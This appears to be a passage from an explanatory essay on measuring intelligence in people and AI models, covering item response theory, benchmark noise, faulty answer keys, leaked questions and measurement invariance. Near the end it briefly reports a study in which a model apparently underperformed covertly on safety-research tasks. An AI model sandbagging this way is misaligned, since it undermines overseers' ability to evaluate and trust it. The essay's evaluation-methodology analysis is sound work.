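The zero point is a convention. If we add 3 to every ability and every difficulty, all the differences stay the same, and so do all the predicted chances. The unit is a convention too. We can double all the abilities and difficulties if we halve the discriminations. (The Rasch model hides this choice by setting every discrimination to 1.)

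This matters to anyone who adds up difficulties. Suppose one system solves items with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and another solves only an item with a difficulty of 2. The second system has the higher total, 2 to 0. If we add 3 to every difficulty, the items become 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the first system has the higher total, 9 to 5. These difficulties therefore can't serve as the areas in Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras's integral, even if everybody agrees on the reference population.

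### Rasch's claim

Rasch claimed that, if his model holds, a comparison between two people doesn't depend on which items they take, and a comparison between two items doesn't depend on who takes them. He called this invariance "specific objectivity", and it follows from the formula. On any item, the logarithm of a person's odds of success is their ability minus the item's difficulty, b. When we subtract Ben's log odds from Anna's, b cancels out and leaves the difference between their abilities.

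A tester can compare two people's abilities without knowing how difficult the items are, by counting only the items that exactly one of them solves. If Anna's ability is one unit higher than Ben's, she is expected to have solved about 73% of these items, whether they are easy or hard. Very easy and very hard items are less likely to be solved by only one of them.

The condition is hard to meet because it requires a single ability to account for all the differences between test takers. Test takers also can't get items right by guessing, one answer can't affect the next, and every item must have the same discrimination. Suppose two items both have a difficulty of 0, but their discriminations are 2 and 0.5. Someone with an ability of 1 has an 88% chance of solving the first and a 62% chance of solving the second, so the first is easier for them. For someone with an ability of −1, the chances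 are 12% and 38%, so the second is easier. Test makers can discard items that don't fit the model, but then the invariance holds only for the items they kept.

Language models seem to come fairly close to meeting the condition on at least one kind of task. Li and colleagues hid a fifth of the mathematics answers and checked how well the fitted formulas predicted them. Given one right and one wrong hidden answer, the Rasch model gave the right one the higher chance of success about 90% of the time. Adding discriminations raised this figure by less than half a percentage point in one set-up and lowered it in others.

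But even a small misfit can affect a ranking. If everyone takes the same items, the Rasch model ranks test takers by how many they solve. The version with discriminations gives more weight to items that separate strong from weak test takers. Qu and colleagues compared this weighted ranking with plain accuracy on seven benchmarks and found that the two diverged more when the discriminations were more uneven. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B rose substantially in the weighted ranking. Estimating task weights from data, rather than having a designer pick them, doesn't make them fully objective, because they depend on the reference population and using them is itself a choice.

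### An example in which the order flips

Suppose 90% of humans and 30% of language models solve item X, while 30% of humans and 90% of models solve item Y. We fit the Rasch model to each group separately and set each group's average ability to zero. If we treat everyone in a group as having average ability, an item's difficulty is minus the natural logarithm of the odds of solving it. For X, this gives −ln(0.9/0.1), or about −2.2, among humans and −ln(0.3/0.7), or about +0.85, among models.

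| Item | Human success | Model success | Difficulty for humans | Difficulty for models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 30% | −2.2 | +0.85 |
| Y | 30% | 90% | +0.85 | −2.2 |

(If abilities vary within each group, the difficulties come out somewhat further from zero, but in the same order.)

The two scales have separate zero points, so we can't compare −2.2 on one with −2.2 on the other. But the distance between X and Y doesn't depend on the zero point. Y is about 3 units harder than X for humans and about 3 units easier for models, so shifting either scale can't make the two agree.

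Fitting humans and models together only hides the disagreement between the two groups, and the mix of test takers then determines which item looks harder. If the pool contains equal numbers of humans and models, 60% of it solves each item, and both items get a difficulty of about −0.4, although they aren't equally hard for either group. If the pool contains nine humans for every model, the difficulties are about −1.7 for X and +0.6 for Y, so Y looks harder.

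Rasch's claim fails here too, because humans are about 3 units more able than models when judged by X and about 3 units less able when judged by Y. The items lack what psychologists call measurement invariance, since a human and a model of equal ability don't have the same chance of solving them.

### How much human and model difficulty differ

The largest comparison is *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), which used answers from a public leaderboard to fit the Rasch model to six benchmarks, each with between 4,354 and 5,870 language models. It then compared the resulting difficulties with measures such as school grade, expert ratings, question length and the number of reasoning steps.

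They used rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures rank the items in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Most of the correlations were weak. The highest was 0.56, for answer length on the MATH benchmark, where the number of reasoning steps had a correlation of only −0.08. The second highest was 0.49, for reasoning steps on a set of school arithmetic problems. On MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, questions with longer answers tended to be easier for models (−0.28).

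Kordi and colleagues call their analysis "more objective" because it replaces human opinions with results that anyone can check. The estimated difficulties also held for newer models outside the sample, whose accuracy fell steadily from the easiest tenth of the questions to the hardest. But the results still come from one reference population. The study is also weaker evidence about humans than it looks, because most of its human measures are only stand-ins, such as answer length, and a long answer isn't necessarily hard for people.

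Real exam results are better evidence. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used questions from four exams, with the difficulty of each question measured in trials with students. For the US medical licensing exam, more than 300 medical students had tried each question. The researchers gave the same questions to 21 language models and fitted the Rasch model to the answers. The table also shows results from Bao and colleagues, who compared the failure rates of their eight models with existing difficulty labels for two sets of competition mathematics problems.

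| Study | Questions | Models | Correlation with human difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Medical licensing | 21 | 0.13 |
| Li and colleagues | English reading | 21 | 0.31 |
| Li and colleagues | US college admission, reading and writing | 21 | 0.30 |
| Li and colleagues | US college admission, mathematics | 21 | 0.39 |
| Bao and colleagues | Competition mathematics (HARP) | 8 | 0.35 |
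| Bao and colleagues | Competition mathematics (E2H-AMC) | 8 | 0.54 |

If human and model difficulties both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.54 means that humans and models agree on which of two randomly chosen questions is harder about 69% of the time. A correlation of 0.13 means they agree about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The low figure for the medical exam exaggerates the disagreement. About three-quarters of its questions were solved by at least 90% of the models, so there is little difference in difficulty to rank. Still, many of its questions resemble item Y. Of the third that students found hardest, 70% were solved by over 90% of models. Questions like item X, which students find easy but most models fail, were very rare, making up at most 1.3% of the questions that students found easy in each of the four exams. However, people wrote these exams for people,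 and a set of tasks chosen to expose the weaknesses of language models could give quite different results.

The RIDE study tried to create such tasks. Li and colleagues used their difficulty estimates to train a language model to rewrite competition problems to be harder for other models. Accuracy was on average about 22% lower than on the original problems. Some of the rewritten problems had only new wording, distracting information or different numbers. On the easiest of these, accuracy fell from 80% to 69%, and on the hardest from 62.5% to 44%. The researchers assume that these changes don't affect the difficulty for humans, but they didn't test this on people, and irrelevant details and awkward numbers can cause people to make mistakes too.

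Human and model difficulty can also agree fairly well. Qu and colleagues estimated the difficulty of the 500 problems in MATH-500 from the answers of 140 language models. Human annotators had sorted the problems into five levels, and the median difficulty for models generally rose with each level. There were exceptions, such as the easiest level in geometry, and difficulty for models varied more within the higher levels. Human and model difficulty are therefore related, most clearly in mathematics, but not closely enough for one to replace the other when the order of individual items matters.

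### A benchmark as a sample of difficulties

Once items have difficulties, *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats a benchmark as a sample of points along a line from easy to hard. A model's score is the average height of its response curve at those points. If most items are easy, the score depends mostly on the easy end of the curve, even if the designer weighted every item equally and never considered difficulty.

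They work out when this can't change which of two models comes first. Suppose a user cares about a particular mix of difficulties, the target mix. The mismatch is the average distance the benchmark's items would have to move along the difficulty line to match that mix. Multiply the mismatch by the fastest rate at which one model's lead over the other can change with difficulty. If the lead on the target mix is greater than this product, the benchmark must rank the models in the same order. For example, suppose the line runs from 0 to 1, the mismatch is 0.1, and the lead changes by at most 0.3 per unit of difficulty. The benchmark then preserves the order of any two models separated by more than 3 percentage points on the target mix.

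This result is useful because it shows which rankings stay the same when the weights change. It relies on the assumption that a model's expected performance depends only on difficulty, which rules out the kind of specialisation that makes X and Y swap ranks.

Sun and colleagues recommend an even spread of difficulties for users who have no particular mix in mind. They prove that this is the only choice that fully protects against the worst case when nobody knows at which difficulties two models differ. Of the 25 benchmarks they examined, 10 had a mismatch of at least 0.1 with an even spread. But whether a spread is even depends on the scale. If we square all the difficulties in an evenly spread set, half of them fall below 0.25.

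The positions of the items also depend on the reference population, which for most of these benchmarks was a group of 12 language models. Sun and colleagues chose models with a wide range of abilities and found that leaving one out made little difference, but this is a weaker test than replacing all 12 with people.

They also found that if a benchmark has no items in some range of difficulty, a model can improve within that range without its score changing. Running the same items more often doesn't reveal the improvement.

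### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Most models take only some of the available benchmarks, and many benchmarks are too easy or too hard to tell models apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, try to solve both problems by applying almost the same formula to whole benchmarks:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that corresponds to discrimination. Models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with them. Suppose every slope is 1. Model A scores 73% on a coding benchmark and model B scores 50%, so A is one unit more capable. B also scores 27% on a mathematics benchmark that A never took, so that benchmark's difficulty is one unit above B's capability. That difficulty equals A's capability, so the formula predicts that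 A would score 50%.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They set the zero point and the unit by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. A different choice of zero point would change the ratio between these numbers, so it is meaningless to say that GPT-5 is 1.7 times as capable as GPT-4. But o1-mini, an early reasoning model, is about halfway between the two, and would remain so after any change of zero or unit.

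The method assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false. They make this assumption for simplicity and because it predicts most scores fairly well, but the errors follow a pattern. Several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Adding more coding benchmarks to the collection would therefore favour Claude.

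How questions are grouped into benchmarks also affects the results, as grouping did for Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains. The method uses each benchmark's average score instead of the answers to individual questions, so splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty gives it about twice the weight.

Ho and colleagues tested how much their results depend on such choices. They changed the anchor, replaced the S-shaped curve with straight lines, and, in 100 separate runs, dropped a random set of benchmarks. The estimated rate of progress among the best models was 0.55 units a year with all the benchmarks, and mostly between 0.43 and 0.64 with the reduced sets.

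The ranking of models may not be stable even when the trend is. GPT-5 and GPT-4 are more than a unit apart, so only a very odd choice of benchmarks would reverse their order. But the ten most capable models in the study were all within about 0.2 units of each other, and o3 and Grok 4 tied at 2.51. Since errors differ systematically between companies' models, the order among these ten could easily depend on which benchmarks are included.

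### Human time as a difficulty scale

A capability of 2.65 is hard to interpret on its own, so Ho and colleagues also translate their scale into time horizons, a measure from the AI evaluation organisation METR. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it typically takes skilled people. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a chosen rate, usually 50%. For example, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take skilled people an hour.

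This scale has a natural zero and a familiar unit, which the scale in item response theory lacks. The two scales are closely related. Ho and colleagues' capability estimates account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of models' time horizons. Their formula converts GPT-4's capability to a time horizon of about 4 minutes and GPT-5's to about 3 hours.

Time is a plausible measure of difficulty when a task consists of many steps that all have to go right. If a model has a 95% chance of getting through each minute of human work without a fatal mistake, its chance of finishing a ten-minute task is about 60%, and its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is 13.5 minutes. At an 80% success rate, the horizon falls to a little over 4 minutes. The choice of success rate can affect rankings, since a steady model may have a longer horizon than an erratic one at 80% but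 a shorter one at 50%.

The scale also depends on whose completion times are used. The person who wrote a program might fix a fault in it in 20 minutes, while an equally skilled newcomer might need three hours and most people would never manage it. Familiarity helps much more with some tasks than with others, so switching from newcomers to people who know the work can change which tasks count as long, and can therefore change the estimated trend. If newcomers took nine times as long on every task, all the horizons would be nine times as long, but the ranking of models and the rate of progress would be the same.

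A deeper objection is that human time may not reflect what is hard for a model. A task that involves reading a long document looks difficult if it takes people hours, even though a language model can process the document in seconds. Kordi and colleagues' results indirectly support this objection. The number of reasoning steps and the length of an answer should both be somewhat related to human effort, but neither consistently predicted difficulty for models.

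METR's tasks are mostly about software, so a horizon of three hours doesn't mean that a model can do any three-hour job. Ho and colleagues found that individual benchmarks varied widely in how well they predicted time horizons. Predictions from two of them, including the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, were worse than guessing the average horizon. These comparisons rest on few models, but they are a reason for caution even within software. Ho and colleagues call this interpretation of their scale "fairly speculative".

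The scale also needs long tasks to measure strong models. When a model solves nearly every task in the collection, the estimate of its horizon depends on extending the curve beyond the data. Longer tasks are expensive to add because skilled people have to spend days or weeks on each one to establish how long it takes.

### Language models as judges of difficulty

Using a language model to estimate how hard a task is would take much less work. Someone might even hope that a model trained on text about every kind of task could replace the difficulty oracle.

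Li and colleagues tested this with their four exams. They gave each of the 21 models the questions with the correct answers and asked how difficult each question was. The models' estimates had an average correlation of only 0.28 with the students' results. GPT-4.1 did best with 0.44, and the newer GPT-5 reached 0.34. The models agreed more with each other than with the students, so agreement between models is poor evidence that their estimates are right. It also suggests a shared bias and explains why combining several models helped only a little.

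The main problem, which the researchers call the "curse of knowledge", is that capable models tend to underestimate how hard questions are for students. When the researchers told the models to answer as a weak student would, the models' accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. The models were also poor at judging how hard questions were for themselves. When a model got one question right and another wrong, it had rated the one it got wrong as harder only about 56% of the time.

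Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, asked models to label questions from a college admission test as easy, medium or hard. They started with 1,443 questions and kept 217 for the main test. They scored agreement with the official labels on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and penalised calling a hard question easy four times as heavily as calling it medium. GPT-4.1 scored 0.578 at its best setting. GPT-5.4 scored 0.197 and labelled fewer than 5% of the hard questions as hard.

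Part of this failure comes from GPT-5 rating questions as too easy overall, even though its ratings partly tracked which ones were harder. It called every easy question easy and no hard question hard, and scored 0.198. But the correlation between its labels and the official ones was 0.46, close to the 0.50 that GPT-4.1 reached at its ordinary setting. Asking GPT-5 to judge as a weak student raised its score from 0.136 to 0.433 on a slightly different set of questions. Letting it reason less before answering also helped, which fits the idea that a model rates questions as easier when it has worked them out.

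A model's behaviour may indicate a problem's difficulty better than its stated opinion does. Bao and colleagues reworded each competition problem in seven ways that kept its meaning and checked how often a model gave the same answer. The less consistent a model's answers were, the more often the other models failed the problem, with a correlation of 0.53 to 0.56. For example, Qwen3-8B solved a problem about complex numbers in its original form but got only two of the seven rewordings right, and six of the eight models failed the original. The connection held even among problems that the model had solved. A single model can therefore give a reasonable estimate of which problems are hard for other language models, but difficulty for students is a separate question.

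ConvBERT predicted difficulty best in the test by Wang and colleagues, scoring 0.625, a little better than GPT-4.1. It is a small language model that they had trained on about 1,000 questions with official difficulty labels, so it had learned what this particular group of test takers finds hard. Wang and colleagues note that the same question can be harder or easier for students in another grade. To predict difficulty for ten-year-olds, or for a new kind of AI system, someone would first have to give them the questions and see who solves them.

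## Random error, faulty items and test takers who do not show what they can do

Even when everyone agrees on the tasks, their weights and their difficulty, a test can give the wrong score. A test taker may guess well or sleep badly the night before, or the answer key may contain a mistake. Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras call IQ tests "poor, unreliable, culturally biased and noisy", but give no figures for the size of these errors.

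### Noise and bias

Noise is error that raises a score on one occasion and lowers it on another, so it shrinks when a tester adds questions or repeats the test. Bias is error that pushes in the same direction every time, so more questions of the same kind don't reduce it. Together they determine how far a score typically is from the true value:

mean squared error = variance + bias²

The variance of a score is its average squared distance from its own long-run average. Suppose the noise in a test has a typical size of 4 points, so the variance is 16, and the test also marks everyone 3 points too low. The mean squared error is 16 + 9 = 25, so the typical error is 5 points. A test four times as long has a quarter of the variance, which gives 4 + 9 = 13 and a typical error of about 3.6 points. Making the test even longer cannot bring the typical error below 3 points.

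For IQ tests, psychologists describe the noise with a number called reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. If an IQ test has a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of 0.95, the standard error of one person's score is:

15 × √(1 − 0.95) ≈ 3.4 points

About 95% of the time, a person's score will be within 6.6 points of the average they would get over many sittings. When we compare two people, both scores contain noise, so the margin for the difference is about 9 points. We can't tell from scores of 100 and 104 who would do better on average, but we can from scores of 100 and 125.

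A test's reliability reflects only errors that vary, such as nervousness on one particular day. Someone who is nervous at every test loses about the same number of points each time, so a highly reliable test can still underestimate that person. Questions that favour one culture can cause the same problem for people from other cultures.

### How many questions it takes to separate two systems

For questions marked right or wrong, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a score as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. If one model scores 70% and another 75%, each on its own sample of 200 questions, the standard errors are 3.2 and 3.1 points. The standard error of the difference is √(3.2² + 3.1²), or about 4.5 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 9 points, so a 5-point lead could easily be luck.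 Each model would have to answer more than 600 questions to bring the margin below 5 points.

A solution that takes fewer resources is to give both models the same 200 questions. An unusually hard sample then lowers both scores, and much of its effect cancels out in the comparison. How much cancels out depends on how often the models succeed on the same questions.

| Questions that only one of the two models solves | 95% margin on the 5-point lead |
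|---|---|
| 80 (no more agreement than chance) | 8.7 points |
| 40 | 6.2 points |
| 20 | 4.3 points |

With 20 such questions, the lead is larger than the margin, so it is probably real.

These formulas assume that each question provides independent evidence. Miller checked this on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several questions about it wrong, so the correct standard error was three times the one given by the simple formula.

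### Different answers from the same model

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports scores from 57.9% to 76.8% across 23 runs of an unchanged set-up on 95 tasks that require software tools. Part of the spread came from the AI grader, which wrote new marking criteria for each run.

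Swings in score between runs can reverse a ranking. *When Elo Lies* (2026) rates models on programming contests the way chess players are rated. Between the first and last of three runs on the same problems, MiniMax-M2 fell from 1832 to 1483 while DeepSeek v3.1 rose from 1365 to 1580.

A total score can also be much steadier than the individual results behind it. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), an AI judge graded the same answers twice. The total changed by about a point, but the outcome changed for 21.2% of the individual prompts.

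Repeating a test doesn't remove the noise that comes from the selection of questions. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 programming problems, with five runs for each of two prompts, and separated the two sources:

variance of the score = (variation between problems + variation between runs ÷ number of runs) ÷ number of problems

On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five, so there was little variation between runs to average out. Even unlimited runs would narrow the margin of error by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most erratic one. Zhou and colleagues could not tell which model was better in 12 of the 15 pairs of models ranked next to each other.

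Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, finds that repetition reduces noise much more. On a coding benchmark with 164 questions, two separately reported scores must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be distinguishable from noise. Comparing the models question by question lowers this to 8 points, and averaging over many answers to each question lowers it further, to between 2 and 4. This is consistent with the limit Zhou and colleagues found, which applies to the score of a single model. When two models answer the same questions, most of the variation between questions cancels out, and most of the remaining noise comes from randomness in their answers.

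Psychologists can't use this method on people. As Wang points out, people can't completely forget their earlier thoughts, so a second sitting isn't an independent repetition of the first.

### Changes of wording and of judge

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) changed benchmark questions in ways that should not affect the answer, such as adding typos, extra spaces and quotation marks. Average accuracy fell by as much as 21%. A single change altered the ranking of six open-weight models (models that anyone can download) in 63% of cases. The most harmful change to individual words lowered average scores across six benchmarks by 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5, although GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning.

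Some of this sensitivity may come from the marking. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and concluded that rigid scoring caused much of the variation. A program that looks for one exact phrase will mark a correct answer wrong if the model words it differently.

Prompt wording can also have little effect on scores. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tried four prompt wordings on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, and accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%. On a benchmark that tests whether AI answers are safe, the wording hardly mattered, but the choice of AI judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score.

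If a tester uses a single prompt and a single judge, their effects stay the same however many questions the test has, so they act like a bias. Adding questions then shrinks the published margin of error without bringing the score closer to the truth. Using several prompts and judges can average out much of this error. Messing estimates that using three of each would roughly halve the standard error on the safety benchmark, at nine times the cost.

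### Wrong answer keys

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions. The reviewers approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Some revisions affected only the answer's explanation. The table shows models' percentage scores before and after the corrections. The last two columns cover only questions where the reviewers changed the problem or the answer.

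| Model | All, before | All, after | Changed, before | Changed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

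Scores on the whole exam rose by about 8 to 11.5 points, but the models' ranking stayed the same except for one broken tie. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. The gains may be somewhat exaggerated. The reviewers used disagreement between AI models and the answer key as one sign of a fault, so they were more likely to catch mistakes that lowered the models' scores than mistakes that raised them.

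*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) also reports wrong or physically impossible answers for 16 of 99 physics questions from the same exam. Exams written for people have this problem too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that the answer key was wrong for two of the 25 multiple-choice questions on a high-school statistics exam.

Wrong answer keys tend to lower scores more than they change rankings, because the same mistakes affect every model. If 10% of the keys are wrong, a model that knows 90% of the answers scores about 81%, and one that knows 60% scores about 54%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 27, but the order stays the same. The order can change if the mistakes fall mainly on questions that one model is good at. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) simulates wrong keys for a coding benchmark. In the simulation, treating the errors as if each model had its own set of wrong keys overstated the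 uncertainty about the gap between two models by two to three times.

Wrong answer keys can change scores a lot when designers build a benchmark from items that earlier models failed, because an item with a wrong key is easy to mistake for a hard one. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), accepting additional correct labels on an image benchmark of this kind raised the score of the best of 103 models from 62.5% to 70.5%. The correlation between the rankings before and after correction was 0.90, so roughly 5% of all pairs of models changed order.

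Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found a way to distinguish hard questions from questions with wrong answer keys. On a hard question, stronger models are more likely than weaker ones to give the answer in the key. If they are less likely to give it, the key is probably wrong. Land and Bikel applied this method to the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks. GPT-5.4, drawing on the opinions of several strong models, judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had wrong keys. However, the method will flag a correct key if the strongest models share a misconception.

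### Leaked questions

Test questions and answers that get into a model's training data usually raise its score. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming problems, had both leaks and faulty marking. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 problems that the o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them. One task required a function called "get_annotation", but its description never mentioned that name.

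These faults affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model with no inside knowledge would struggle to score much above 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them included details from the software's later release notes. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce some of the official solutions or task descriptions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, but it did not estimate how much such knowledge had raised them or whether it had changed any rankings.

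*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) found 47% of the questions in the TruthfulQA benchmark online. Across the 12 benchmarks in the study, models tended to do better on leaked questions and worse on badly written ones. Removing the badly written questions changed the ranking of models by more than chance would explain.

If all the models have read the same websites, they share the advantage, so a leak that reaches only one model distorts a comparison more. Land and Bikel may have found such a case in Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model that scores other models' answers. On questions whose answer key was wrong, it agreed with the key 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen the keys in training, although its developers could have produced the same pattern by tuning it too closely to the benchmark.

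### Ability that a test misses

A low score may also result from how someone took the test. In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024) distinguishes performance on a test from the capability behind it. A dog would score zero on a written intelligence test because it can't read, although it clearly has some intelligence.

People can underperform because they are anxious, don't care about the result, have a disability or have never seen this kind of question. Testers can often address these causes. Practice questions help with an unfamiliar format, a blind person can listen to the questions, and a reward may persuade a bored test taker to try. Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras also mention Daniel Tammet, an autistic man who recited the first 22,514 digits of pi. An IQ test doesn't measure this ability, and better testing conditions wouldn't change that. The designer would have to add a memory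 task, which would change what the test measures.

AI systems can fail for similar reasons. Zhou and colleagues limited most models' answers to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a response without usable code scored zero, even if the model could have solved the problem with more tokens. A model may also fail to repair a program because it has no way to run the code. Prompting can also affect scores. When Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step before answering, 2.4 times as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

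A model can also perform below its ability. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on tasks framed as safety research, and about 16% on matched tasks framed as research into making AI more capable. Repeating the test with the safety framing would only have given a more precise estimate of the lower figure.

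### Whether a score is a lower bound

Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras conclude that a test score is a lower bound on true intelligence. This conflicts with their description of IQ as a noisy estimate, because noise raises scores as often as it lowers them. In the example with a reliability of 0.95, about half of test takers score above their own long-run average. An IQ also compares people with one another, and test makers set the average to 100. A test that leaves out some abilities therefore can't underestimate everyone's IQ at once. It underestimates people who are unusually good at the missing tasks and overestimates those who are unusually bad at them.

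The claim is more plausible for a simple count. If someone solves 40 problems on a test, they can solve at least 40 problems. But even this holds only if the correct answers come from the ability the test is supposed to measure.

Guessing can raise a test score above what the person knows. Suppose someone knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions, each with four choices, and guesses the other 40. On average, they will get 10 of those right and score 70. A tester can correct for this by subtracting a third of a mark for each of the 30 wrong answers, which brings the score back to 60. But this correction assumes that people guess at random. Balepur and colleagues found that strong models could answer 21% of the questions in one benchmark from the choices alone, without working out what the question was.

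Coaching can also raise a score above a person's true ability. Someone who practises letter series for weeks may learn the tricks without getting better at other kinds of reasoning. Leaked questions can inflate scores too, as when GPT-5.2 solved the 31 nearly impossible problems. Selective reporting has the same effect. A company that ran the tool-use benchmark 23 times and published only its best result would claim 76.8%, when the average was 69.4%.

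A correct answer is strong evidence of ability only if the problem is new to the test taker and the answer is hard to guess. Under those conditions, a correct answer is better evidence of ability than a failure is of inability, since people and machines can fail at things they are able to do.

Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras's main argument against using scores to rank individuals depends on the score being a lower bound. If the score is an estimate with a known margin on both sides, a large enough gap between two people's scores shows who would do better on tests of that kind, but not who would do better on a different set of tasks.

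### Which errors depend on the observer

Most of these errors would occur even if all testers agreed on what to measure. Such errors threaten objectivity no more than a thermometer's errors do. Testers can reduce chance variation by using more questions and more runs, correct wrong answer keys and replace leaked questions. As they do this, their results should move closer together.

But experts can't settle every answer key. The answer to a physics question about metal fatigue in Humanity's Last Exam depends on an assumed maximum number of load cycles. The key assumes 10 million, but *The Answer Is Not the Argument* notes that 1 million is an equally standard choice. A model that chooses 1 million loses the mark because of the question writer's preference. Judges of AI safety can similarly disagree about whether a refusal is adequate. Averaging their verdicts gives a stable score for that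 panel, but a stricter panel would give a different one.

The tester also chooses the conditions of the test. A model's scores with and without a calculator can both be accurate, and neither is the single true score. A tester can average over many wordings of a prompt, but must still decide which wordings to include and whether to include questions full of typos.

Whether the effect of anxiety counts as error depends partly on what the tester wants to know. If a nervous candidate scores much higher in a quiet room, a psychologist may treat the lower score as an error, while an employer hiring for a stressful job may find it more useful.

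## Whether the same score means the same thing for humans, animals and machines

Even after a tester has corrected all these errors, the same score may mean different things for a person and a language model. If both score 70 out of 100, the person can probably handle many problems outside the test about equally well, while the model may be good at little except questions of this kind. Psychologists faced the same problem when they compared people with different first languages or cultures, and they worked out a condition that a fair comparison has to meet.

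### Measurement invariance

That condition is measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply to AI models a definition that the psychologist William Meredith gave in 1993:

P(result | ability, group) = P(result | ability)

The bar means "given". Once we know a test taker's ability, learning whether it is a human or a machine should not change the chance of any result.

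Testers can't observe ability directly, so they need a substitute. The simplest method is to match test takers from both groups on their total score and compare them on each item. Suppose people and language models take a 20-item test in which one item is a number series and another asks how often a letter occurs in a word. The table gives invented success rates.

| Total score | Series: people | Series: models | Letters: people | Letters: models |
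|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 22% | 60% | 15% |
| 10 | 50% | 52% | 80% | 35% |
| 15 | 80% | 82% | 95% | 60% |

People do much better on the letter item than models with the same total score, so the item is not invariant. The series item works about equally well for both groups. Models have a small lead on it because the groups are matched on total score. A model that loses 45 percentage points on the letter item must make them up elsewhere to reach the same total, or about 2.4 points on each of the other 19 items.

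This method finds only items that are out of line with the rest of the test. If every question is in English, a brilliant person who reads little English does badly on all of them. This lowers their total score, so the tester matches them with less able English speakers and may find nothing wrong with any item.

Confirmatory factor analysis is a more elaborate method. It describes each answer with an equation:

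answer = base level + loading × trait + noise

The loading measures how strongly the answer depends on the trait the test is meant to measure. Researchers fit the equation to each group separately and check whether the base levels and loadings agree across groups. If only the loadings agree, the test meets a weaker form of invariance.

Sühr and colleagues compare loadings for a personality-test item meant to reflect open-mindedness, in which people rate how far they are "inventive" and find "clever ways to do things". The item's loading was 0.60 among 470 people and 0.25 across 100 runs of GPT-4. Squaring the loadings shows that open-mindedness accounts for 36% of the variation in people's answers and about 6% in GPT-4's. The comparison treats repeated runs of one model as a population, which is debatable. The researchers also had to drop 18 of the test's 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same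 answer to them every time.

Invariance can also fail between two AI models. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A developer could raise a model's score by training it further on law, but it would be odd to call the model more generally intelligent as a result. The same score would then mean different things for this model and for one without the extra training.

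### The general factor in people

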